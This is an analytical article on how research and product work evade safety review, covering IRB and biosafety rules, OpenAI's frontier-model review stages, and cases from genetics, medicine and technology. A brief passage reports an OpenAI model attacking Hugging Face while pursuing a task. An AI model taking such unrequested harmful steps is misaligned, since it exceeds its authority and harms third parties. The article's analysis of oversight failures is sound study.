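# How unauthorised research and commercial pressure get past safety review

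## What safety review is and the ways work gets past it

In a safety review, people other than those doing the work decide whether an experiment, a test or a product release may go ahead given its risks. In the late 1970s the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, discovered that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had no memorandum of agreement on file for Charles Thomas's gene-splicing experiments at Harvard Medical School. Thomas had sat on the committee that wrote the safety rules. His grants for the experiments were frozen for five months while Harvard and NIH investigated, and both concluded that his laboratory had followed the safety rules throughout. In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a paper for the US National Bioethics Advisory Commission, Cook-Deegan attributes the confusion to NIH, Harvard and Thomas alike.

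An authorisation is the permission a review grants, with its conditions and limits. Work is unauthorised if people do it without the authorisation their organisation or regulator requires, before they have it, or beyond its terms. Thomas seems to have lacked a document more than a permission. It is not always so easy to tell whether work was authorised, because a permission often has several parts and more than one body may have to grant them.

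### The reviewing bodies

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) sets out the review procedure for research on people in *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021). The researcher submits a proposal and the consent form to an institutional review board (IRB), a committee that must approve the study before it starts. An IRB has at least five members, including at least one who works mainly in science, one who works mainly outside it, and one who has no tie to the institution. A member with a conflicting interest may supply information but takes no part in the review. The members decide by majority, and they can approve the study, require changes first, or reject it with written reasons, to which the researcher may reply.

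Approval covers a study within the constraints the IRB sets. If a study requires review by the full committee, the committee normally reviews it again at least once a year, with exceptions such as studies that have only data analysis left. Researchers must report any change they want to make, and they may not make it until the IRB approves, unless it is needed to remove an immediate hazard to a subject. The IRB can suspend or end its approval if the researcher departs from its terms or subjects suffer unexpected serious harm. The institution's officials may refuse a study that the IRB has approved, but they may not overrule the IRB when it withholds approval.

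An IRB considers a narrower range of risks than the word "safety" suggests. HHS tells IRBs to weigh the risks to subjects against the benefits and the knowledge gained, and to leave out the possible long-range effects of applying that knowledge. An IRB could therefore follow its rules and still approve a study that was safe for the volunteers but dangerous for everyone else.

Laboratory work with recombinant DNA (DNA that researchers have joined together and that can copy itself in a living cell) goes to the institutional biosafety committee. NIH's grants policy, *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, requires each organisation under its rules to keep a standing committee, which checks that the procedures, staff and facilities are adequate. UC San Diego's guide for its researchers, *NIH Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid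 Molecules*, makes the head of the laboratory responsible for getting approval before work begins and staying in touch with the committee throughout the work. At an institution that takes NIH money for such research, the rules bind researchers even if their own project has other funding, according to an NIH brochure for researchers. Working without the committee's approval, or letting it lapse, is a violation that the institution must report, according to William & Mary's page for its researchers, *Federal Regulations*. NIH can respond by suspending or ending the organisation's grants for this research.

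The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) was the national committee above the local committees, and it advised NIH on gene-splicing rules from the mid-1970s. It first met in February 1975, on the day a conference of biologists at Asilomar in California ended, and adopted the conference's draft statement as interim rules for federally funded work. It later reviewed proposals to insert genes into patients, and had considered 149 of them by December 1996, according to Cook-Deegan. Its role has since shrunk. NIH's *Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1994) required local committee approval, RAC review and NIH approval before one class of experiment could begin. For the corresponding class in a later edition, NIH asks for approval by the NIH Director and the local committee.

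At an AI company, the reviewers are usually colleagues. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the firm, which works under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). This safety framework is OpenAI's published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards, and who decides. Staff test a model and send the group a report on its capabilities. If the model has crossed a danger threshold, the group also assesses a report on the planned safeguards, and then recommends release, more testing or stronger protection. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. In its *Update on safety and security practices*, OpenAI made that committee independent, under Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and promised it briefings on the safety evaluations for major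 releases. OpenAI and Microsoft also set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to approve releases of OpenAI's models.

The most important difference here between the advisory group and an IRB is that OpenAI's leaders can go ahead against the group's advice without breaking their own rules, whereas a university official cannot approve a study that the IRB has rejected.

### Experiment, internal deployment and release

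AI work can do harm while a team trains and tests a model, while the company's own employees use it, and after outsiders get access to it. A rule may cover only one of these stages.

OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages. During research, staff train and test models in sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments. In internal deployment, employees use a model for practical work, and in external deployment, people outside the company can use it. A model now needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next.

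OpenAI's other documents cover models less consistently. The *Preparedness Framework* applies to every frontier model OpenAI plans to release. It also covers agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) deployed only internally, if they are significant and substantially advance the capability frontier. A model still in development is covered if OpenAI's forecasts point to a possible severe risk before release. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, covers models deployed externally and only "in some cases" those deployed internally, with respect to the risk that a model gets round human oversight.

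In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from rewards for its actions. This is the nearest thing in AI to reviewing an experiment. The guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express noted in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

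The gaps matter in judging whether a team broke the rules. Employees could work with a powerful model for months without breaching a rule that applied only at release. A release decision is any decision to let people outside the developing team or company use a model, so the decision to run a limited trial, such as the GPT-4 test in India, counts however few people took part.

### Six routes past review

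The routes are easiest to tell apart with invented examples.

People may start an experiment too early because they misunderstand the permission they have. In 1977, a researcher working with the rat insulin gene mistook the RAC's provisional approval of a piece of carrier DNA for the NIH director's certification, which the rules also required. Laboratories were passing news of approvals along by telephone, and Cook-Deegan adds that the responsible NIH office admitted it was badly understaffed. Heavier penalties would do little to prevent this kind of mistake.

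People sometimes get work past safety review by deliberately concealing it. For example, a team leader might log a test of a restricted model as routine maintenance so that nobody asks to see the safety file. Reviewers depend heavily on what researchers choose to submit, so the US Department of Health and Human Services requires institutional review boards to have a procedure for deciding which projects must be checked with someone other than the researchers.

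Researchers can also avoid review by moving the work to a different country or employer. For example, a surgeon whose hospital refuses a trial might operate on the first patient at a clinic abroad. Moving abroad does not always work, because the HHS rules also apply to federally supported research outside the United States. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, broke American rules by treating patients in Israel and Italy. Moving to an employer that those rules do not cover may work better.

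Teams can also change the work after approval. For example, a company might approve a chatbot that answers questions, then give it control of the user's browser three weeks later. OpenAI treats a significant change in how people can use a model, such as letting customers retrain it or publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), as a new case for review if the old report no longer fits. But somebody has to judge which changes are significant, and a series of small ones may never trigger a new review.

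In a management override, a manager proceeds without a required review or against the reviewers' advice. For example, a vice-president might tell the team to launch on Monday and send the risk report when it is ready. Whether an override counts as unauthorised work depends on who has the final say. OpenAI's leaders are allowed to reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, but they would break their own framework if they launched a covered model without sending the group a report.

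The last way is to cut the time for review until it cannot affect the outcome. For example, a safety team might receive the finished model on Thursday when the company has already announced the launch for Friday. Everyone signs in the right order, so a check of the signatures would find nothing wrong. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* refers to reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. In the same article, Johannes Heidecke, who led the preparedness work, responds that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". He may be right, since automated tests can find in hours what took people weeks. A short review is a sham only if a bad result could no longer delay the launch, which cannot be judged from the review's length alone.

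### What unauthorised work is not

Scientific fraud concerns whether the results are true, so a researcher can commit it by inventing data in a study that an IRB has approved. Running an unapproved experiment is not scientific fraud if the researcher reports it accurately.

Some risky work is legal because no review covers it. From 1980, American researchers could not get federal money for work on human in vitro fertilisation, because the rules required approval from an ethics board that no longer existed. Private centres continued the work with fees and donations. According to Cook-Deegan, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment observed in 1988 that the government had thereby lost its most direct way to steer the field away from unacceptable practices. The centres needed no federal authorisation, so they were not evading review, but this did not reduce the risks to patients. Bootlegging,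 a term from innovation studies for working on an idea without management's knowledge or permission, is also a separate matter unless the idea needed a safety review.

An AI system can take a harmful step that nobody asked for. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes how an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI, while trying to complete a task. Unauthorised work is work that people do without permission, and the attack alone does not show whether the staff had permission to run the model in that way.

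### Three incentives, and the evidence for them

Commercial pressure comes from revenue, launch dates and the fear that a rival will be first. It affects the whole company and reaches the laboratory through its managers. It can lead a company to change its safety rules as well as tempt people to break them. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without them. The company would have to confirm the facts, judge that the change did not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce it, and stay more protective than the rival. Work under the adjusted safeguards would then be authorised, even though competition had prompted the adjustment.

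Researchers can badly want scientific priority, the credit for being first with a discovery, even when no money is at stake. Cook-Deegan cites intense competition among genetics laboratories as one reason news of permissions spread by telephone. Patents can tie priority to profit, so the two are hard to separate in some of the cases.

Career rewards, such as a post, a promotion or the next grant, go to the individual and may conflict with the employer's interest. According to Cook-Deegan, Thomas led Harvard's biosafety committee to believe that it was holding up his NIH grants by being slow to approve his laboratory. He later admitted that he "misspoke". In this case the incentive influenced the reviewers, who did not want to cost a colleague his grant money.

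Scientists and companies that get past review probably leave different evidence. A scientist who wants credit for being first has to publish, which invites questions about permission, while a company that gains from using a model internally can keep quiet. Investigated cases may therefore over-represent scientists. A case can show in detail how people got past a review and who knew, but not how often this happens, because cases come to light through particular inquiries. A request for government files exposed Thomas's missing agreement, and a reporter for the journal *Science* exposed the insulin gene experiments. Court testimony and company documents add similar detail, but the people who provide it may have a side to defend.

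Measuring how often work gets past safety review requires surveys, which depend on what respondents will admit. Researchers use formal models to work out why a person or firm would go ahead, given assumed gains and penalties, but these models don't show whether real people face those gains and penalties. To identify causes, researchers run experiments that change one thing, such as a deadline, and hold the rest steady, usually with lower stakes than a real launch.

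## Investigated cases in genetics and medicine

In 1977, Axel Ullrich, a German postdoctoral fellow at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), mistook the RAC's provisional approval for the NIH director's certification. He had been in the United States for six months. His experiment is unusually well documented because the university sued the drug company Eli Lilly in 1990 for infringing two insulin patents. The lawsuit brought out laboratory notebooks, private letters and notes of telephone calls, which contained facts that the first investigators had missed.

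### The insulin gene at San Francisco

Researchers clone a gene by splicing it into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, and putting the plasmid into bacteria, which copy it as they multiply. In January 1977 NIH had certified only two plasmids for work with mammalian genes. The UCSF team tried one of them, pCR1, without success. They preferred pBR322, which Francisco Bolivar and Raymond Rodriguez had designed in Herbert Boyer's laboratory at the same university. It was easier to use, and its designers expected it to pass less readily from one bacterium to another.

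The UCSF team had reason to hurry because Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard and a group at the City of Hope hospital in California were also trying to clone the insulin gene. Cook-Deegan writes that people worked around the clock near the end of such a contest, while the RAC met once a quarter. Stern (1995), in *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research*, thinks the word "race" hides how much the groups' aims differed. University laboratories also had students to train and general questions to answer, and Gilbert told Stern that insulin was only one application of his group's wider research. At UCSF, however, William Rutter, who chaired the biochemistry department, recalled that his programme had turned "almost solely" to isolating genes.

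The RAC met from 15 to 17 January and approved pBR322 provisionally, pending more data. Boyer phoned Rodriguez from Miami with the news, and Rodriguez phoned Ullrich. Ullrich told Rutter he intended to go ahead, and Rutter agreed without checking. Another postdoctoral researcher, Peter Seeburg, cloned the rat growth hormone gene in the same plasmid, so Ullrich, a newcomer, was not alone in the misunderstanding.

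At a laboratory meeting on 4 February, Ullrich and several colleagues learned that the NIH director had not certified the plasmid pBR322. What they did after that date can't be explained as an honest mistake. UCSF's biosafety committee later reported that they made no new clones but grew and examined the ones they had. The committee found "no satisfactory explanation" for this. On 1 March Howard Goodman, who ran the laboratory, heard from William Gartland, the head of NIH's recombinant DNA office, that the plasmid was still uncertified. The next day Ullrich confirmed that he had cloned the insulin gene, the first mammalian gene anyone had cloned.

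Goodman told Rutter about the problem on 4 March. He contacted Eli Lilly on 9 March and met its staff on 14 March. In his notes of that meeting, he listed "money for lab" and "consulting" among the things he wanted in return. Between those dates he met Genentech, a start-up working with Boyer, which offered him a consultancy, shares, and money for salaries and equipment. On 15 March he called Genentech again and wrote down: "Lay low. Not approved. Can't apply for patent yet."

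Rutter telephoned DeWitt Stetten, NIH's deputy director for science, sometime between 16 and 19 March. He later testified that he had meant to "convey the fact, but not to create a need to disclose". The two men decided against a formal report and agreed that the laboratory would destroy the clones. Ullrich said he destroyed them on 19 March, six weeks after the laboratory meeting.

He destroyed the bacteria and kept the purified DNA. Rutter and Goodman recorded this decision in identical registered letters, which they sent each other on 22 and 25 March. They reasoned that the DNA itself was not dangerous. This was sensible as a safety argument, because the fear in 1977 was of living bacteria that might multiply and escape. But the DNA also held the scientific result, which the team had obtained with a plasmid its competitors were not allowed to use.

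NIH certified another plasmid, pMB9, on 18 April. Three weeks later the team sent *Science* a paper saying it had used pMB9, and in the same month the university applied for a patent. Rutter and Goodman announced the achievement at a press conference on 23 May without mentioning the violation. Neither had told the university's biosafety committee. Its chairman heard rumours from a technician in May and raised the matter in June, but the committee said afterwards that it had known too little to see that anyone had broken the rules.

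Gartland apparently learned of the violation on 9 September, when Nicholas Wade, a reporter for *Science*, called to ask about it. Wade's article appeared on 30 September. The Harvard Crimson then reported that scientists were asking how the Californians had finished so fast when the Harvard group was taking much longer. The city of Cambridge had banned such experiments until early 1977, which weakens the comparison. The newspaper also repeated the Californians' claim that they had destroyed the material as soon as they realised their error, which is hard to reconcile with the meeting on 4 February.

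At a Senate hearing in November, Rutter testified that no commercial interest had prompted the use of pBR322 and that the patent application was not based on it. Investigations by UCSF and NIH ended with "no further action".

### The patent judgments

Dillin, the trial judge in the Lilly case, took a much harsher view in December 1995. Cook-Deegan reprints this part of his judgment. Dillin relied heavily on a comparison of the DNA fragments in the *Science* paper with those in the laboratory's records. Fragments from separate cloning experiments would normally start and stop at different points along the gene. Of the four fragments described in the paper, three started and stopped at the same points as clones that Ullrich had made in pBR322, and the fourth matched other data from the same work. The expert who made the comparison told the court that one of the matches could have arisen by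 chance in a second experiment, but he would not have expected the others.

The expert was Walter Gilbert, who had led the rival group at Harvard. Ullrich himself and an expert for the university agreed with him that the fourth fragment was highly unlikely to turn up again by chance, so the point does not depend on a rival's evidence alone.

Dillin found that the researchers had knowingly violated the NIH rules after 4 February and had published data from the forbidden plasmid under the name of a permitted one. Rutter and Goodman testified that, contrary to their letters, they had destroyed the DNA, but he did not believe them. He also found that Rutter had not been candid with the Senate, and that commercial interests had driven the continued use of the results. He held the patent unenforceable because the university had deceived the patent office. He thought nobody could know whether the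 university would have applied first if its researchers had followed the rules that bound their competitors.

The appeal court reversed that ruling. Lourie (1997), in *The Regents of the University of California v. Eli Lilly and Company*, applied the test that a false statement to the patent office counts only if a reasonable examiner would have thought it important to the patent decision. The method worked with either plasmid, so the examiner would have decided the same way whichever one the application named. A breach of the NIH rules would not have mattered to the examiner either. The court called it "unfounded speculation" that the university might otherwise have lost its place in the queue.

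This did not clear the researchers. Lourie wrote that pBR322 "appears to have been used", and the court did not need to decide how far they had broken the NIH rules. The university lost most of the case on other grounds. Its first patent described rat insulin DNA but claimed the insulin DNA of vertebrates, mammals and humans, and the court held those claims invalid. The court also agreed with Dillin that Lilly had not infringed the second patent.

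The legal result still matters for incentives, because the university's patent policy entitled the inventors to half of any net royalties, and after the appeal the violation did not prevent a patent from being enforced. The head start was worth less than it must have seemed in March 1977 because, according to Stern, Genentech was the first to synthesise and patent human insulin. He attributes this to the company's focus on a single commercial goal.

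By forbidding pBR322, the rules also led the team to switch to a riskier plasmid. In May 1977, researchers at the University of Washington reported that pBR322 in weakened bacteria was among the safest combinations then available, and NIH certified it on 7 July. By then Ullrich had repeated the cloning in pMB9, which Cook-Deegan describes as technically inferior and less safe.

The RAC had "approved" a plasmid that nobody was yet allowed to use, and final permission took almost another six months. This delay is a better reason to criticise the procedure than to defend the researchers who broke it. The safety data did not exist in February, so they would have carried on in the same way even if the plasmid had later proved dangerous.

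When Rutter reported the violation to Stetten at NIH, the agency stood to lose almost as much from publicity as UCSF did. Congress was considering bills that would have put strict legal controls on gene splicing, while NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, wanted to keep the rules flexible and leave review to the universities as far as possible. Cook-Deegan thinks that news of the violation in the spring of 1977 might have changed the outcome in Congress. He doesn't claim that this was why Stetten agreed to keep the matter informal, and there's no direct evidence that it was.

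By the end of the decade, the debate had moved away from danger. Yi (2025), a historian of science, describes how worries about biosafety gave way to complaints about the effects of regulation and academic patenting on scientific competition and laboratory culture. Dillin's judgment is a late example, because he was troubled by deceit and unfairness to competitors and said little about whether the bacteria could have hurt anyone.

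### A missing document at Harvard

The accusation against Charles Thomas, whose memorandum of agreement was missing from NIH's files, became public soon after Wade's article. Thomas had called the dangers of recombinant DNA "imaginary", which made him an easy target. Investigators interviewed the researchers who worked for him, and none said that he had ever broken the rules, whatever he thought of the rules themselves. Both Harvard and NIH had many other documents about his experiments.

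Thomas had pressed Harvard's biosafety committee to approve his laboratory for experiments at the second-highest level of physical containment. The laboratory never received that approval because its ventilation was inadequate, and Thomas later left for the Scripps Clinic. Cook-Deegan calls the pressure unethical but distinguishes it from a violation of the safety rules.

The immediate consequences fell on Thomas, who had complied with the safety rules but lost the use of his gene-splicing grants for a time. The UCSF researchers, who had violated the rules, faced no further action. One explanation is that officials in Washington could easily spot a missing form, but only someone who compared the UCSF insulin paper with the notebooks could have seen that it named the wrong plasmid. An auditor who checked only the files would have flagged Thomas and passed the paper.

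### Martin Cline's patients in Israel and Italy

Martin Cline headed the haematology department at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). In May 1979 he and his colleagues asked the university's IRB for permission to try gene therapy on patients with sickle cell disease and other inherited disorders of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. They planned to remove some of a patient's blood-forming cells, expose them to DNA containing a working gene, and return them.

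The evidence came from mice whose bone marrow Cline's team had completely destroyed with radiation. The team then put in treated cells and gave the mice a poison that killed any cell without the new DNA. Even under these conditions, the gene worked only weakly and for a short time. The plan for patients, which nobody had tested in animals, left out the poison and would not have destroyed all of the marrow, so the treated cells would have had to compete with a much larger number of untreated ones.

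The IRB had grounds to review the proposal because it involved patients, and the biosafety committee because it involved recombinant DNA, but at first each deferred to the other. Cline's team then proposed cutting the DNA into fragments before using it, so that it would no longer count as recombinant and the biosafety committee would not need to review it. In Cook-Deegan's view, this change arguably made the experiment more dangerous for the patients and less likely to help them, because cells tend to take up such fragments in long repeated rows that are harder to regulate.

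The IRB wanted outside experts to review the proposal. Cline resisted because he did not want competitors to learn his ideas. After some months of argument, he suggested a panel himself, and the university let him reject direct competitors. All four consultants it chose judged the experiment premature. This is strong evidence against him, since he had been able to exclude the people most likely to want him to fail.

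Martin Cline of UCLA treated two patients before the university's institutional review board (IRB) had ruled on his proposal. On 10 July 1980, at Hadassah University Hospital in Israel, he gave a 21-year-old woman with thalassaemia, an inherited blood disease, about 700 million treated cells, and he repeated the treatment the next day. On 15 and 16 July he treated a 16-year-old girl in Naples. Both patients also received radiation to part of their bone marrow to make room for the new cells. The IRB rejected the proposal the day after the second treatment in Naples, following a 14-month review.

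Cline had told the Israeli hospital that he would not use recombinant DNA, which helped the experiment pass the hospital's review. He told both patients the same thing. But he used the recombinant DNA without cutting it, because he lacked the equipment and skill to cut it and because it was more likely to work uncut. He therefore had a form of permission in Israel, but he had obtained it by describing the treatment falsely.

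Rumours of Cline's experiments spread among haematologists over the summer. French Anderson, an NIH scientist interested in gene therapy, passed them to John Fletcher, the bioethicist at NIH's hospital. Fletcher telephoned Cline at a Montreal hotel, and Cline denied having done the experiments. In September NIH wrote to UCLA's chancellor to ask whether Cline had done them, and in October the *Los Angeles Times* published the story. Cline also tried to persuade his UCLA colleagues to keep quiet about the recombinant DNA.

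Cline defended himself by saying that he had acted for the patients' sake. A doctor may try an unproven treatment if nothing better is available and it has some chance of helping. Cook-Deegan, who relies mainly on a journalist's book and on NIH's files, rejects the defence on both counts. Doctors were already testing drugs to remove the excess iron that builds up in thalassaemia patients, and both of Cline's patients later took them and lived for more than a decade. Cline also went ahead before an Italian collaborator had the results of laboratory tests on whether the gene would work in human cells.

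The experiment could not even show that the treatment was safe. The woman in Israel was soon back in hospital with a dangerously abnormal heart rhythm. Iron in her heart muscle was a far more likely cause than the gene therapy, but she was so ill that nobody could rule the therapy out.

The investigations ended in May 1981. Cline resigned as head of his department and lost several grants before they were due to end. For three years he had to attach the investigators' report to any application for NIH money, for human research or for work with recombinant DNA. Cook-Deegan thinks the punishment was fair and well aimed, because it damaged the reputation that Cline had probably hoped to enhance. Only Cline was punished, although the university had let two committees defer to each other and had allowed an applicant to veto his own reviewers.

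NIH later changed who reviewed gene therapy proposals. From the mid-1980s the RAC developed a list of more than a hundred questions for applicants and discussed their proposals in public. Its members knew the field but did not compete directly with the applicants. A university committee can find it hard to refuse a colleague who brings in money and publicity. The RAC, as a national committee, had less to fear from refusing the researchers who followed Cline.

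### He Jiankui's edited embryos

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos whose DNA he had altered with CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. His target was CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV commonly uses to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but fertility clinics could already wash sperm to prevent a father from passing on the virus, so the children did not need the alteration to be born without HIV. Changes made in an embryo, unlike those in Cline's treatment, can pass to later generations.

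He Jiankui was an associate professor at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, on unpaid leave since February 2018. He had also founded Direct Genomics, a gene-sequencing company that had raised more than 200 million yuan from investors. At a conference in Hong Kong a few days after the news broke, he said that he had paid the patients' medical costs himself, that university start-up money had covered some of the sequencing, and that his company had not been involved. The university said that it had known nothing of the gene-editing experiment. Provincial investigators reported in January 2019 that he had raised the money himself, had deliberately avoided supervision, and had been seeking personal fame and gain. These accounts leave the company's role uncertain. A famous founder would have been good for its business, but this does not prove that the company paid for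 the work.

The investigators also found that he had forged the ethics approval. The document named a private hospital in Shenzhen, which said that its ethics committee had never met to discuss the project and that it suspected the signatures were false. Chinese rules barred people with HIV from assisted reproduction, so he arranged for other men to take the fathers' blood tests. Unlike the committees Cline misled, which were examining a proposal, the committee in He's case had not examined anything, and its supposed approval served to reassure everyone else.

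Several scientists abroad knew about He Jiankui's work. Craig Mello, an American Nobel laureate who advised Direct Genomics, learned of the pregnancy by email in April 2018. Mello replied that he disapproved and did not want to hear more, and he remained an adviser for months. Stanford University investigated three of its researchers who had been in contact with He and concluded that they had taken no part in the work, had told him of their serious concerns, and had urged him to obtain ethics approval and proper consent. These scientists objected privately, but none of them made the plan public, which left the decision with He. They may have considered the information confidential or believed that he would obtain permission, and no international body was responsible for receiving such reports.

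In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted He Jiankui, who had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos, of practising medicine illegally. It sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. It also convicted two of his collaborators. A third child with edited genes had been born by then. China has since made it a specific crime to implant an edited human embryo.

Private interest in embryo editing has returned. In 2025 Preventive, a San Francisco company, announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether the technique could be made safe, and Manhattan Genomics started up in New York with a similar aim. Research on embryos in a dish is lawful in much of the United States if no federal money pays for it, so neither company was evading review by doing it. But since 2015 Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications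 for trials that would begin a pregnancy with an edited embryo, so an American company cannot get permission for one, however good its data are. In May 2025, three professional and industry bodies in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium.

In 1997, Cook-Deegan reported hearing of a pregnancy under way after doctors moved the nucleus of a patient's egg into a donor's egg to avoid an inherited disease. A private institution was apparently responsible, but he could not find out even which country it was in. The procedure could spare a child a serious illness, and he thought the case for forbidding it was weak. He preferred a body that could refuse permission for the time being and reverse its decision later. If a regulator is banned from considering applications, it never sees the data, and a company that wants to go ahead has a reason to look for another country.

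### The cases nobody investigated

No reviewing committee uncovered the problem in any of these cases through its own checks. Reporters brought Ullrich's, Cline's and He's experiments to public notice. Rivals and colleagues had already been talking about Ullrich and Cline, and they would have had much less to talk about if the experiments had failed or produced useful but dull results. The known cases are therefore likely to involve famous people and striking claims more often than unauthorised work in general does.

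Cook-Deegan counted two known violations of the recombinant DNA rules by 1997, one inadvertent at first and one deliberate, and no known violations of the voluntary moratorium that preceded the rules. He called the rules a remarkable success, and he may well be right, because many researchers at first believed the hazard was real and later feared that a scandal would lead Congress to intervene. But two known violations are also consistent with a larger number that no reporter heard about. Known cases can also be hard to use as evidence. In the mid-1990s, NIH cut off a researcher's funding over embryo work that may have overlapped with federally funded research, and neither side disclosed enough for an outsider to tell whether he had broken a rule.

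What a case seems to show also depends on how long investigators look and what they can compel people to hand over. If the University of California had not sued Lilly, Ullrich's experiment would probably still pass for a brief misunderstanding that the laboratory corrected at once. The documents that contradicted that account lay in private files for years. Other cases that officials closed as honest mistakes may have had a second stage like the one after 4 February. Some accusations that look damning on paper may also not hold up once someone interviews the staff, as happened with the one against Thomas.

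Causes are also hard to identify from violations alone. Competition was intense in the insulin case, and Cline kept his plans from competitors, but this doesn't establish that competition leads people to evade review. Gilbert's group was after the same gene as the UCSF researchers, and nobody is known to have accused it of using an uncertified plasmid. The UCSF researchers themselves had delayed their experiments to wait for a better plasmid before they misheard the news. Estimating the effect of competition would require comparing laboratories under strong and weak pressure, including all those that waited for permission.

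A single well-documented case is better suited to testing claims about how review works. If someone proposes adding a second committee to make an experiment safer, the Cline case is a reason to ask which of the two will read the proposal. Anyone who trusts informed colleagues to raise the alarm has to account for the people who knew about the pregnancies in He's experiment.

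## Technology experiments on the public without clear approval

Martin Cline misled his patients about the DNA he was giving them, but they knew the treatment was experimental. In four technology cases, most of the people affected did not know they were part of a test. An engineer at Google sent self-driving cars down roads that the project had ruled out. Facebook altered what its users read. A London hospital gave patients' records to the AI company DeepMind to test an app. Researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to argue with strangers on Reddit under invented identities.

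### Google's cars on forbidden routes

Anthony Levandowski was in charge of hardware for Project Chauffeur, Google's secret self-driving car project, according to Salon (2018). The cars drove on public roads with a human safety driver, and their software kept them off certain routes. In 2011 Isaac Taylor, a Google executive, learned that Levandowski had changed the software during Taylor's paternity leave so that he could take the cars on those routes. Charles Duhigg reported the incident in a 2018 profile for *The New Yorker*, after Levandowski had become the central figure in a trade-secrets lawsuit between Uber and Waymo, the company that grew out of the project.

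Levandowski and Taylor went for a drive in a self-driving Prius, with Levandowski as safety driver. Slashdot's *Former Top Waymo Engineer Altered Code To Go on 'Forbidden Routes'* reports that the Prius boxed in a Camry, in a situation a human driver could easily have handled by slowing down. The Camry spun out, and Taylor injured his back when Levandowski swerved to avoid it.

Levandowski later emailed a video of the incident to colleagues and called it an invaluable source of data, according to Jalopnik's *The Engineer In The Google Vs. Uber 'Stolen Tech' Case*. Google did not punish him, and he allegedly kept using unapproved routes. Google denied that its car was to blame and said the other car had "failed to yield to traffic". The magazine relied on an anonymous source for its account of the drive, so this evidence is weaker than the notebooks and letters in the insulin case. California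 did not require companies to report such incidents until 2014. Google had reported 36 under the new rule by the time the profile appeared.

Google had authorised tests on public roads, but not on these routes. Levandowski, a senior member of the project, removed a limit that the project had set for itself, and no outside body had to approve the change. According to KQED, a Californian broadcaster, Duhigg portrays him as the kind of risk-taker Google's leadership wanted. That might explain why he kept his freedom after the crash.

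Levandowski argued that someone whose job is to advance technology cannot make safety their "No. 1 concern", because it is always safer to leave the car in the driveway. The Truth About Cars' *Freeway Spinouts and Injuries* (2018) calls this hard to dispute but points out that he was also risking the safety of everyone else on the road. His argument justifies testing on public roads, but not leaving the permitted routes, where Google already had plenty of real traffic to learn from.

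### Facebook's news feed

For one week in January 2012, Facebook hid some friends' posts from users to study the users' moods. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) report the results for 689,003 people in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. The researchers wanted to know whether emotions spread between people who only read each other's words.

In one experiment, Facebook left some positive posts out of the News Feed, the page where users see their friends' posts. In a parallel experiment, it left out some negative ones. Software counted a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a standard list. Each targeted post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out at a given viewing, depending on the user, but people could still find it on the friend's own page. For control groups, Facebook left out a similar proportion of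 posts at random.

Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote about one fewer positive word and 0.4 more negative words per thousand in their own updates. Users who saw fewer negative posts wrote 0.7 fewer negative words and 0.6 more positive words per thousand. The largest of these effects was tiny, at 0.02 standard deviations.

The small average effect is the best argument that the experiment was harmless, but an average over roughly 155,000 people in each group could hide a strong effect on a few of them. The researchers also counted words without asking anyone how they felt. They could not have known beforehand that the effect would be small, because they ran the experiment to find out whether hiding cheerful posts would make people gloomier.

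Kramer worked at Facebook, and the other two authors were at Cornell University at the time. All three designed the research and wrote the paper, while Kramer ran the experiment and analysed the data. Cornell's institutional review board (IRB) decided that the project fell outside its programme because Facebook had conducted it "for internal purposes". In effect, university researchers could help design an experiment on people and publish the results without their own IRB's approval, as long as a company employee carried it out. It was also odd to call the purposes internal when the results were published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), a leading scientific journal.

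The paper treats every user's acceptance of Facebook's Data Use Policy as informed consent. Someone who accepts general terms when opening an account learns nothing about a particular experiment and has no chance to decline it. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (2014), Verma, the editor-in-chief of PNAS, wrote that the data collection "may have involved practices" not fully consistent with informed consent and the chance to opt out. The journal expects its authors to follow the Common Rule, the US federal policy on human subjects. Verma explained that the rule did not bind Facebook as a private company or prevent the authors from using its data. The journal did not retract the paper.

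### Hospital records and a kidney app

On 30 September 2015 the Royal Free, a National Health Service (NHS) hospital trust in London, agreed to let Google's DeepMind process about 1.6 million partial patient records. The records identified people who had come for treatment in the previous five years, according to Inside Privacy's *UK hospital DeepMind trial failed to comply with UK data protection law*. DeepMind needed them for Streams, an app to alert staff to acute kidney injury (a sudden loss of kidney function).

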